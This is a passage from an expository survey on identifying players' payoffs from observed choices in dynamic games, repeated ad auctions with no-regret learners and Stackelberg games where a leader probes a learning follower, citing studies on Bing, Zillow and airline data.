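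Rolland and colleagues give an example from finance, in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. With two levels of volatility in productivity, the rank was only 552. The researchers then assumed that the payoff was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. This assumption identified the payoffs exactly, not just up to a constant, because no combination of the three quantities is the same in every state and action.

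### Rivals who also choose

When there is a rival, the observer faces the averaging problem from one-shot games as well as the unknown future. Freihaut and Ramponi study Markov games, in which the players' joint actions determine the next state. Even the payoff averaged over the rival's choices then depends on the unknown *V*. They show that averaging causes no problem in a zero-sum game if each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's. The rival's choices then add the same amount to the payoff from each of a player's actions, so the observer can still see the differences between those payoffs. Most cases of interest don't meet this condition. For example, a firm may profit from entering a market only if its rival stays out.

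Liu and Lin (2026) show in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that the two problems require different kinds of variation. They consider a firm with *M* possible states whose rivals have *B* possible combinations of actions. A rival's policy is how often it takes each action in each state. The observer knows the discount factor and the form of the noise, and the firm's payoffs stay the same across environments.

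The first obstacle is that there may be only one transition law. The hidden additions *h*(*x*) − β*E*[*h*(*x*′)] cancel out no matter what the rivals do, so observing more rival policies doesn't reveal them. They leave *M* − 1 numbers unknown, besides the overall constant. If payoffs can depend on the state and everyone's actions in any way, the observer needs a second transition law.

The second obstacle is too few rival policies. Suppose demand is either weak or strong, and one rival either enters the market or stays out. The table shows an amount that might be added to the firm's payoff regardless of what the firm does.

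| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Added if the rival stays out** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Added if the rival enters** | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| **Average if the rival enters 20% of the time in weak demand and 50% in strong** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average if it enters 40% and 90% of the time** | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Average if it enters 20% and 90% of the time** | 0 | −0.4 |

The additions average zero in both states under the first policy and −0.4 in both under the second. In either case, they give the firm no reason to prefer one state to the other, so they affect no choice under any transition law. Under the third policy, they make weak demand more attractive, so a firm that can influence future demand will act differently.

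A dynamic game can reveal *W*, which a one-shot game cannot, because the firm can affect which state comes next and the rival behaves differently in different states. *W* still stays hidden if its average under each observed policy is the same in every state.

Counting these hidden payoffs gives the number of policies the observer needs. There are *MB* possible additions, one for each state and combination of rival actions. To stay hidden under *E* policies, their average under each policy must be the same in all *M* states, which imposes (*M* − 1)*E* conditions. At least *MB* − (*M* − 1)*E* hidden dimensions therefore remain. Only the overall constant can remain if the payoffs are to be identified, so

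$$E\ \ge\ \left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Liu and Lin prove that this number of suitably chosen policies, together with two transition laws, is also enough. With two states and a single rival that enters or stays out, the formula gives three policies. If the firm has two actions, it has eight payoffs, and the observer can determine at most seven independent combinations of them. In a numerical example with three policies, one transition law determined six combinations and two laws determined all seven.

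The number of policies the observer needs grows quickly with the number of rivals. Ten rivals that each enter or stay out have 1,024 combinations of actions, and with 12 states the observer would need 1,117 policies. If each rival affects the firm's payoff separately and these effects add together, 12 policies are enough. With such restrictions, a single transition law can also be enough, though the observer may then need more policies.

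### Identified but badly measured

These policies can be almost identical. Liu and Lin give the example of a rival that acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 in different environments. Such policies can identify the payoffs in principle, but the observer has to detect very small effects in noisy choices. If the firm's payoff falls by 1 when the rival enters, moving from one policy to the next changes the firm's average payoff by only 0.001. If rival policies differ by about η, the precision of the weakest estimate falls in proportion to η, so a tenth of the variation requires about 100 times as much data.

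The problem is worse for payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly, such as an extra loss when both enter. If the rivals' private reasons for acting are independent, their actions are also independent in each state. The joint effect on the firm's payoff, beyond each rival's separate effect, then shows up only when both rivals change their policies. If each rival's probability of entering changes by 0.05, the signal is about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With a tenth as much variation in each probability, the signal is 100 times smaller and the observer needs 10,000 times as much data. Liu and Lin prove that adding transition laws, or more policies within the same narrow range, cannot remove this penalty.

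Liu and Lin simulated 2,000 markets with one rival and varied how much its policies differed. When η fell from 0.4 to 0.02, the typical confidence interval for the best-measured effect of the rival widened from 0.3 to 8.8, while the interval for an effect unrelated to the rival stayed at about 0.11. Conventional confidence intervals could also be too narrow, because they ignore errors in the estimated rival policies and transition law. In a simulation with two rivals and 500 markets, one nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time. They propose a method that accounts for these errors, and its coverage was close to 95 per cent with 8,000 markets.

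Liu and Lin then examined how much American Airlines' choices could reveal about its payoffs from competing with Southwest. The data covered 241 routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. An airline counted as active on a route if it made at least 12 departures in a quarter. Each of the 12 states combined a level of demand with whether each airline had been active in the previous quarter. They split the data into six groups by period and distance so that Southwest's policy would differ between groups.

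Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 observations, which left little variation. Liu and Lin grouped the data in five ways, and in three of them Southwest's policies varied no more than they would by chance. Some of the remaining variation may not be useful, because routes in different groups also differ in other ways, such as fuel prices, that could affect American's payoffs.

In the main analysis, the data determined 42 independent combinations of 48 payoffs. Some involved Southwest, but even the best-measured of these had a confidence interval 52.7 units wide. One unit multiplies the odds of an action by about 2.7, and American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information. The data were also compatible with payoffs that ignored Southwest. Liu and Lin therefore present the exercise as a check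 on the data, not as an estimate of Southwest's effect.

### Predictions without known payoffs

An observer who cannot identify the payoffs may still be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that the prediction is safe exactly when watching the player in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible payoffs further. All payoffs that fit the old behaviour then lead to the same new behaviour. The observer can check this condition from the transition laws and discount factors alone. The condition fails for the longer-lasting engines, because a manager's response to them would distinguish A from B.

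Rolland and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid where wind pushes a traveller off course. The traveller can't affect the wind, so the payoffs are never identified. But after four environments with different wind patterns, further environments added no information, and the observer could predict the best route under any other pattern. In the investment example, the observer could use data from firms facing volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 to predict investment at a volatility of 0.6, even without the assumption about the three quantities. By contrast, data from two discount factors in the same environment are not always enough to predict behaviour under a third.

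When a player has a rival, the prediction also depends on what the rival will do. In the demand example, an observer who has seen the first two policies can ignore the added payoffs if the rival switches to a policy halfway between them, because the added payoffs would average −0.2 in both states. Under that policy, the rival enters 30 per cent of the time when demand is weak and 70 per cent when it is strong. The observer cannot ignore the added payoffs if the rival switches to the third policy.

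An observer who has identified a firm's payoffs up to a constant still can't answer every question about a new policy. Liu and Lin point out that the observer can use these payoffs to predict the firm's best response to any given behaviour by its rivals under any given transition law. To predict how the rivals will behave, the observer also needs the rivals' payoffs and some way of telling which equilibrium the firms will reach. The observer also can't calculate the firm's total welfare. If β is 0.95, for example, adding 1 to every payoff raises the firm's lifetime value by 20 without changing its choices. The observer can calculate how much better off the firm would be under one set of rules than another, because the constant cancels, but not whether it would be better off leaving the industry for an alternative outside the model.

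## Watching players who are still learning

American Airlines and Southwest had years to learn each other's habits, so an observer can reasonably assume that each knew what to expect from the other. Many players never reach that point. An advertiser bidding for space beside internet search results, for example, may meet new competitors every day. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, show what an observer can infer about such a bidder without assuming equilibrium. They assume only that the bidder has low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned the bidder much more than its actual bids did.

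### One inequality for each alternative bid

Advertisers in these auctions pay only when somebody clicks on their ad. If a click is worth *v* to an advertiser, its average payoff is *v* times its average number of clicks, minus its average cost. The auction platform knows the rules and everybody's bids, so it can calculate what would have happened if the advertiser had always bid *b*′ instead. Let Δ*P*(*b*′) be the change in clicks and Δ*C*(*b*′) the change in cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every alternative bid *b*′,

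$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+\epsilon.$$

The only unknowns are *v* and ε, and the inequality is linear in both. Nekipelov and colleagues define the rationalizable set as all pairs (*v*, ε) that satisfy every inequality. The set is convex because any point between two pairs that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it.

For example, suppose a higher bid would have won 0.10 more clicks per auction and cost 0.06 more. If the advertiser has no regret, 0.10*v* can't exceed 0.06, so a click is worth at most 0.6. If a lower bid would have lost 0.10 clicks and saved 0.03, a click is worth at least 0.3. If the advertiser may have regret of up to ε, the limits become 0.3 − 10ε and 0.6 + 10ε.

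| Allowed regret per auction, ε | Possible values of a click |
|---|---|
| −0.015 | 0.45 only |
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.80 |

The smallest regret that fits the data is −0.015, at a value of 0.45. At that value, the advertiser earned 0.015 more per auction than either alternative would have. This is possible only if the advertiser changed its bid over time and timed the changes well. If it had always made the same bid, that bid would be one of the fixed bids in the comparison, so regret could not be negative and every value from 0.3 to 0.6 would fit equally well.

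The observer doesn't know how much regret the advertiser had. A common solution is to report the value with the smallest regret, here 0.45, but this is another rule for breaking ties. If the advertiser's true regret was 0.01, a click could be worth as little as 0.2 or as much as 0.7.

A platform that runs too many auctions to recalculate them all can use a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of auctions, so halving the error takes about eight times as many auctions. Estimates that assume equilibrium improve at almost the same rate. Hartline notes that an observer who can't recalculate the auctions may still be able to estimate the set if the bidder experiments enough and the observer knows how likely the bidder was to try each bid. If the observer can assume low swap regret,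 a stricter condition, the set is smaller.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to ad auctions on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The auctions followed the generalised second-price (GSP) rule, under which higher bids generally win better positions and each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Bidding less than a click is worth can be profitable under this rule. The data covered one week and nine accounts in the same industry whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour. Each account contained many ads with separate bids.

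For each ad, the researchers inferred the advertiser's value by choosing the one that minimised regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. This share was practically zero or negative for about 30 per cent of the ads in an account, and spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent for the rest. The researchers interpreted high regret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of the inferred value.

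These results depend on the assumption that a click was worth the same all week. If its value changed, an advertiser that was bidding well could appear to have high regret. The researchers could not check the 60 per cent figure because nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth.

### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the method on 120 participants whose values they had assigned. Each group of five competed for five ad positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A participant's value was the amount they received per click, which was set at random to 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used the GSP rule and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always a best response. Some participants knew their value, while others had to work it out from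 their earnings.

The participants never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even when they knew their values and bid under the VCG rule. But their regret fell to around 15 per cent of the best possible earnings by the end. Nisan and Noti treated the first half of each session as practice and estimated the values from the second half.

| Auction rule | Error when minimising regret | Error when assuming equilibrium |
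|---|---|---|
| VCG | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| GSP | 25.5% | 28.9% or 30.6%, depending on the method |

Only the difference between 25.5 and 30.6 per cent was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The weaker assumption therefore did not make the estimates less accurate. The same procedure also worked for both auctions, whereas the equilibrium methods had to be designed for each one. But the estimates from all the methods were typically wrong by about a quarter.

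The estimates were least accurate for participants with low values. Those with a value of 21 earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with a value of 45 earned within 6 per cent of that benchmark. Under the VCG rule, the estimates were off by about 40 per cent for the first group and 13 per cent for the second. Someone with a low value does best by accepting a poor position, and Nisan and Noti suggest that participants found this frustrating and kept trying to win. Because they bid high, the regret method overestimated their values. In the GSP auctions, its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137 per cent of the true value. High regret therefore doesn't always mean that a player is still learning, although Nekipelov and colleagues had interpreted it that way on Bing.

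In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) point out that frustrated bidders outside a laboratory can leave. They also suggest that the laboratory method failed because it minimised regret relative to earnings, which favours high values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the errors reported here come from minimising absolute regret.

Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow. Most had small budgets, so their bids may have contained too little information to infer their values. The researchers could still compare the agents' bids with the ones Zillow recommended by assuming that each agent had the value that minimised the regret from its own bids. Even under this assumption, about half of the agents who ignored the recommendations would have done better by following them.

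### Allowing for imperfect learners

In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti improved the estimates by averaging all possible values instead of using only the one with the least regret. They weighted each value by *e* to the power of −λ times its regret, where λ measures how strongly players avoid regret.

One of their examples comes from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which people played simple games for 200 rounds. The row player chose between up and down, and the column player between left and right. Down paid the row player 9 against left and 10 against right. Up paid 0 against right and *x* against left, and Nisan and Noti hid the value of *x* from themselves. The column player chose left 68 per cent of the time. At that frequency, the row player would be indifferent between up and down if *x* were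 about 13.7, so 13.7 is the equilibrium estimate.

The value 13.7 also gives the least regret, because in games with two actions each, regret is lowest where the two fixed actions earn the same. Because the row player chose up only 11 per cent of the time, regret would rise by 0.61 if *x* were 1 higher, but by only 0.07 if *x* were 1 lower. Values below 13.7 are therefore more plausible than values above it, and with λ = 3 the weighted average is 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

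Across 108 sessions, this method had a typical error of 2.3 in the hidden payoff, compared with 3.3 for minimising regret and 3.4 for assuming equilibrium. In the GSP auctions, the error fell from 8.0 coins to 5.1. Averaging pulls estimates towards the middle of the range the observer considers, which was 0 to 22 in the test on the simple games. Wider ranges also gave good results, but a well-chosen range helps. However, when Nisan and Noti used the fact that some games were constant-sum to combine both players' data, minimising regret was more accurate than this method.

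Low regret can also be the wrong assumption for players more sophisticated than simple learners. Nisan and Noti note that players who use threats to sustain cooperation may have high regret. In the prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 5, two players who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round, so an observer who assumed low regret would get their payoffs wrong.

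### One missing number or a whole table

In all these tests, the observer knew nearly everything about the game. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and gave the observer the other seven. In the auctions, the observer knew the rules and had to infer only the value of a click. If the observer doesn't know any of a player's payoffs, each fixed action still gives one linear inequality, but these are far too few to determine the payoffs. With ten actions per player, low regret gives ten inequalities for 100 unknown payoffs, while correlated equilibrium gives 90.

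These inequalities can still be informative. Suppose the poacher and the ranger are both still learning, and an observer records where they go.

| | Ranger in the north | Ranger in the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Poacher in the north** | 5% of nights | 45% |
| **Poacher in the south** | 20% | 30% |

As before, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the poacher's gains from choosing the north when the ranger is in the north and in the south. Having no regret about not always going north requires 0.20*d*<sub>1</sub> + 0.30*d*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0, and having no regret about not always going south requires 0.05*d*<sub>1</sub> + 0.45*d*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0. No informer fits both conditions. If *d*<sub>2</sub> is −1, for example, *d*<sub>1</sub> must be at most 1.5 and at least 9. The observer can rule out the informer because the poacher tends to be in the north when the ranger is not. If the two chose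 independently, both conditions would involve the same weighted average of *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, and together they would show only that the poacher was indifferent between north and south.

But this conclusion requires zero regret. An informer with *d*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *d*<sub>2</sub> = −1 would have a regret of 0.3 per night, and one with payoffs a hundred times smaller would have a regret of 0.003. If the observer allows any regret, an informer with small enough payoffs will fit. Choosing the payoffs with the least regret doesn't help either. A genuine poacher with gaps of −3 and 1 has a regret of −0.3, and multiplying the gaps by ten lowers it to −3, so there is no minimum. Auctions avoid this problem because the costs are in money, which fixes the scale. A principal who pays no-regret players can bring the same unit into other games.

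In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) consider a case between these extremes. An advertiser chooses among *k* options, such as ad positions, each with its own unknown value. The observer sees what every option costs in each round and which one the advertiser takes. The changing costs put bounds on how much more one option is worth to the advertiser than another, just as the licence fees did for the value to a company of entering a market.

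Regret here means the loss compared with the best option at each round's costs, and the observer knows a limit *f*(*T*) on the advertiser's total regret over *T* rounds. The method keeps track of all the values that are consistent with this limit and predicts the option that is best for the largest share of them. When a prediction is wrong, the advertiser's actual choice rules out some of these values. Alaei and colleagues prove that someone who followed the predictions would have a total regret of at most a constant times

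$$k^{4}\,\big(f(T)+1\big)\log T.$$

Predictions are judged by regret because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good options. The guarantee depends on *k*<sup>4</sup>, where *k* is the number of options. With ten options, *k*<sup>4</sup> is 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only for very long records.

### What the order of moves adds

If the game stays the same, regret depends only on how often each combination of actions occurs, but the order of the actions can contain more information. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) studies players who respond to each other's last action according to the logit formula. Suppose the ranger goes north on a random 25 per cent of nights. The table compares a poacher and an informer who respond in this way with a precision of 1.

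| | Poacher | Informer |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes north after the ranger was in the north** | 10% | 85% |
| **Goes north after the ranger was in the south** | 70% | 45% |
| **Goes north overall** | 55% | 55% |
| ***d*<sub>1</sub>** | −2.2 | 1.7 |
| ***d*<sub>2</sub>** | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Both go north equally often, and each combination of locations is equally common in the two records. An observer can still tell them apart within a few weeks, and estimate both payoff gaps, from what each does after seeing the ranger. In any two-player game of this kind with two actions each, the sequence of moves reveals four response probabilities, one for each payoff gap, while the long-run frequencies contain only two independent numbers.

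Aguirre Salazar and colleagues propose an estimator that uses only the long-run frequencies, so it lacks this advantage. They tested it on a simulated game of chicken in which the data came from a correlated equilibrium instead of the responses the estimator assumes. The average error in the payoff weights was 0.155 with 500 observations, 0.433 with 1,000 and 0.131 with 2,000, so more data didn't reliably reduce the error. In a traffic simulation without coordination, the estimator predicted 72.6 per cent of drivers' actions correctly. It predicted equally well whether the researchers fixed both drivers' precision at 1 or estimated the two values as 1 and 3, so good predictions didn't show that the estimates were right.

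The speed of learning can also reveal how much is at stake for a player. Suppose Row, at the bridge, uses exponential weights with the learning rate that Hartline recommends for 10,000 rounds, and Column always yields. After 1,000 rounds, Row goes 77 per cent of the time if going is worth 1 more than yielding, and 91 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more. By the end, Row almost always goes in both cases. As with precision, the observer has to know the learning rate to separate its effect from that of the stakes. An opponent who knows how Row updates can learn more by choosing the actions that Row reacts to.

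Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimated values and learning speeds for thousands of advertisers on Bing over two weeks. They first inferred the value of a click from regret. They then assumed that advertisers adjust their bids every hour in the direction that would have raised their last payoff, and estimated the size of these adjustments from the bids. The table shows the model's average error in predicting later bids, either under similar conditions or in daytime periods when bids were unusually high compared with the night-time bids in the data.

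| Prediction method | Similar conditions | From night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Immediate best response | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best machine-learning forecast from past bids | 10.4% | 19.1% |

Past bids were the best guide while conditions stayed the same, but the learning model was more accurate when conditions changed. Much of the model's advantage came from data on the clicks and costs of alternative bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network similar data, the network did almost as well.

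They also found that advertisers' payoffs probably depended on more than clicks. When they allowed for the possibility that advertisers also cared about how visible their ads were, the median error under similar conditions fell from 9.3 to 7.8 per cent. An observer who assumes that only clicks matter may therefore misjudge what a click is worth.

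## Probing a player by changing one's own strategy

An observer who takes part in the game can change a player's situation directly, whereas most of the observers discussed so far have had to wait for prices, rivals or the weather to change it. Suppose the observer is the ranger in a Stackelberg game. The ranger, the leader, commits to patrolling the north on a certain share of nights. The poacher, the follower, learns this share and responds to it. Each new share changes the choice the poacher faces, and the ranger can pick the share that will reveal the most about the poacher's payoffs.

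### Best-response regions

Let *q* be the share of nights on which the ranger patrols the north. Suppose hunting in the north rather than the south changes the poacher's payoff by *d*<sub>1</sub> = −3 when the ranger is in the north and by *d*<sub>2</sub> = 2 when the ranger is in the south. The average change is then −3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 5*q*. The poacher's best response is north when *q* is below 0.4 and south when *q* is above 0.4, so the ranger's possible strategies divide into two regions.

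A ranger who knows none of these numbers can find the boundary by binary search. The poacher goes north when *q* is 0 and south when *q* is 1, so the boundary lies between those values. The ranger keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining interval.

| Share of nights in the north, *q* | Poacher's response | The boundary is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | South | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | North | 0.25 and 0.5 |
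| 0.375 | North | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | South | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

After ten midpoints the interval is about 0.001 wide. The poacher is indifferent at the boundary, so the boundary's position gives the ratio of *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>2</sub>, as a mixed equilibrium would. The responses on either side also show the direction of the preference, because an informer would go south at low *q* and north at high *q*. They reveal neither the scale of the payoffs nor *W*, the part that depends only on what the ranger does.

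In larger games there is a region for each action of the follower. It contains the leader strategies *x* for which action *b* is at least as good as every alternative *b*′:

$$\sum_a x(a)\,\big[u(a,b)-u(a,b')\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

These inequalities are linear in *x*, so every region is convex and has flat sides. If the ranger can patrol three areas, the possible strategies form a triangle, and straight lines divide it into regions.

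Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) point out in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that the follower's payoffs affect the leader only through these regions. Suppose the ranger loses 10 from poaching in an unpatrolled north, 3 in an unpatrolled south and nothing where the ranger is on patrol. If the poacher goes south, the ranger loses 3*q* per night, which reaches its minimum of 1.2 at the boundary. If the poacher goes north, the ranger loses at least 6. The ranger's best strategy is therefore *q* = 0.4, provided the poacher, who is indifferent at that point, goes south. This payoff of −1.2 is the ranger's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn with a fixed strategy if the follower best responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour.

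To make this decision, the ranger needs to know where the boundary is and which way the poacher goes on each side of it. In a larger game, the leader needs accurate boundaries only around its best strategy. It doesn't need to know how the follower would rank actions elsewhere, as long as it knows that no strategy there is better.

### Regions that are hard to find

Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala extended this kind of search to larger games in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). As Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli explain in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the method first samples random strategies until it has found a point in each region, then searches along lines to locate the boundaries. The number of probes in the second stage grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the number of digits of precision.

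The first stage can require exponentially many probes in some games, as Binghui Peng and colleagues showed in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019), because some regions are tiny but not empty. Suppose a leader with 20 actions is looking for the region in which one particular action has a probability of at least 1/2. Only about one random strategy in 520,000 lies in it. The leader could find this region by trying each action on its own, but that method doesn't work for a small region in the interior. If the leader has never seen a certain response, the follower might never choose it, or might choose it only in a region the leader has missed. The leader can't tell which is true, and a missed region might contain the leader's best strategy.

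If no region is tiny, a polynomial number of probes is enough. This assumes that the follower responds perfectly to each new strategy as soon as the leader adopts it.

### When the follower is still learning

A no-regret learner may take a long time to respond to a new strategy. The delay matters little if the leader already knows the learner's payoffs, because the leader can keep playing a strategy close to the best one and the learner will eventually respond as the leader wants. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, this lets a leader get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value.

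Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that a leader that must also discover the learner's payoffs cannot guarantee this against every no-regret learner, even if the leader knows that those payoffs come from one of the two games in the table.

| Actions of leader and learner | Leader's payoff in both games | Learner's payoff in game 1 | Learner's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
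| Up, right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the learner always does better by choosing right, so the leader does best by always going down, earning 0.1 per round. In game 2 the learner does better by choosing left when the leader goes up and right when the leader goes down. If the leader goes up half the time, left is a best response, and the leader earns 0.5 per round.

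Suppose the learner chooses right in every round. A leader whose algorithm works well in game 1 will respond by going down almost all the time. In game 2 the leader sees the same actions, so its algorithm also goes down almost all the time. It then earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, and after a million rounds it has earned about 400,000 less. The learner has almost no regret, because right is its best response to a leader who nearly always goes down.

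A learner who always chose right would not be a no-regret player, because a leader who always went up in game 2 would give it a regret of 1 per round. The learner in the proof therefore tracks how far the leader's total payoff has fallen below 0.1 per round, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm if this shortfall passes a threshold. The threshold grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the learner's average regret still goes to zero. But it is high enough that the shortfall will hardly ever reach it if the leader's algorithm works well in game 1.

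Short experiments don't help the leader. To find out whether the learner prefers left when the leader goes up, the leader has to go up often enough that the learner would lose a significant amount by ignoring it. A learner who only needs low average regret by the end of the game can ignore any experiment that takes up a negligible share of the rounds. In game 1, the leader loses 0.1 every time it goes up, so it would lose too much in an experiment long enough to force a response.

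The theorem is about the worst case. Its proof constructs a separate learner to defeat each leader algorithm, and the payoffs of ordinary learners may be much easier to infer. But the learner in game 2 benefits from its behaviour, earning about 1 per round instead of the 0.5 it would earn if the leader discovered its payoffs, so a player who wanted to hide its preferences might deliberately do the same. The theorem doesn't apply to a principal who can pay the learner, since payments change what each action is worth to the learner.

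### Learners whose habits the leader knows

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also show that the leader can succeed if it knows more about how the learner learns. In both of their examples, the leader sees the learner's probabilities in each round, not just the action the learner takes.

One example is a learner who always shifts its strategy in a direction that would have raised its payoff against the leader's last strategy. A learner with two actions can only shift towards one or the other. The ranger patrols with some share *q* and checks whether the poacher then becomes more or less likely to go north. The ranger learns the best response to *q* in two rounds, even if the poacher's behaviour has barely changed, so binary search is almost as fast as before. A leader with *m* actions can run up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such searches, one for each pair of its actions. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar leave open whether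 a similar approach works for learners with more than two actions.

In the other example, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights, with step sizes that the leader knows. Under exponential weights, the logarithm of the odds between two actions changes each round by the step size times the difference in their payoffs. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the poacher is equally likely to go north or south. The ranger patrols the north, and the poacher's odds of going north fall from 1 to 0.74. This lowers the logarithm by about 0.3, so *d*<sub>1</sub> is −3. The ranger then patrols the south, and the odds rise to about 0.90, an increase of about 0.2 in the logarithm, so *d*<sub>2</sub> is 2. The ranger has learned both gaps, including their scale, in two rounds. If the learner's updates contain random noise, which a learner might add to hide its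 payoffs, the leader can repeat each action and average the results.

Once the leader knows the payoffs well enough, it commits to a single strategy for the rest of the game. The best strategy in theory is usually on the boundary of a region, where the learner is indifferent and could choose the wrong action forever without any regret. The leader therefore has to stay a safe distance inside the region. If the ranger patrols the north with a share of 0.4 + *m*, the poacher loses 5*m* on each night in the north, so a poacher with a total regret of at most 50 can go north on at most 10/*m* nights. The table shows what the ranger could lose over 10,000 nights, compared with the Stackelberg value.

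| Share of nights in the north | Loss from the safety margin | Largest loss from the poacher going north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 300 | 4,670 | 4,970 |
| 0.44 | 1,200 | 1,070 | 2,270 |
| 0.50 | 3,000 | 350 | 3,350 |

If the ranger isn't sure where the boundary is, the margin also has to cover that uncertainty. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that with a well-chosen margin, the leader's total loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than √(*T f*(*T*)), where *f*(*T*) is the limit on the learner's total regret. This bound still holds if the estimation errors are small enough, but it doesn't include what the leader loses during the earlier probing. They also construct a game in which no fixed strategy can guarantee slower growth, even if the leader knows the learner's payoffs exactly. For a learner whose regret grows like √*T*, the leader's average loss per round falls like *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>,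 so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

### The cost depends on the kind of regret

Brown and colleagues are more optimistic about learners in general. They prove that if no region is tiny, a leader can find a nearly optimal strategy by playing repeatedly against any learner whose regret stays low throughout the game. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which only requires the learner's regret to be low by the end. In game 2, a learner with low regret throughout would have to respond to a long enough run of up even near the start, when the leader loses very little by playing one.

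However, probing can take an enormous number of rounds. The learner may respond to the leader's average behaviour since the start of the game, so the leader has to play each new strategy until it outweighs everything that came before. If the learner responds to a new strategy only once it makes up 90 per cent of the rounds played so far, each probe multiplies the total number of rounds by ten. If the total is ten after the first probe, it is ten billion after the tenth.

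The leader needs far fewer rounds if the learner has low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of the game, not just from the start. Online gradient descent, a standard learning rule, has this property. Such a learner has to respond to recent changes whatever happened earlier, so the leader can make each probe about the same length, and the total number of rounds grows only polynomially.

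Brown and colleagues show that the leader sometimes cannot avoid needing exponentially many rounds. They construct games in which each of the leader's actions has a matching reply that pays the learner 1. There are also safety replies, each of which pays the learner 2/3 against either of two leader actions. A mean-based learner, such as one using exponential weights, favours the replies that would have earned the most in total so far. Suppose the leader has played action *i* for *n*<sub>i</sub> rounds and action *j* for *n*<sub>j</sub> rounds. The reply that matches *i* would have earned *n*<sub>i</sub>, and the safety reply for the pair would have earned 2(*n*<sub>i</sub> + *n*<sub>j</sub>)/3. The matching reply is ahead only if *n*<sub>i</sub> is more than twice *n*<sub>j</sub>. A leader who tests its actions one after another must therefore play each more than twice as long as the one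 before, so the fortieth test takes over 500 billion rounds.

A learner with low swap regret reveals its replies much sooner in these games. If it kept using a safety reply while the leader played action *i*, it would soon have done better by replacing every use of that reply with the matching one. Brown and colleagues prove that the leader then needs only a polynomial number of rounds, so meeting this stricter standard makes a learner easier to exploit.

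Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, obtain a similar result for followers who forecast the leader's strategy and best respond to the forecast. They require the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that over every long enough stretch of the game, the average forecast in the rounds where it leads to a particular response must be close to the leader's actual average strategy in those rounds. Under a mild condition on the size of the best region, a leader who doesn't initially know the follower's payoffs can explore for a while and then commit to a strategy. The leader's average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value, which is the most any sequence of strategies can earn in the long run.

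| Type of follower | Rounds the leader needs if no region is tiny |
|---|---|
| Responds perfectly at once | Polynomial |
| Has low regret over every long stretch | Polynomial |
| Has low regret at every point since the start | Exponential in the worst case |
| Has low regret only by the end | No guarantee is possible |

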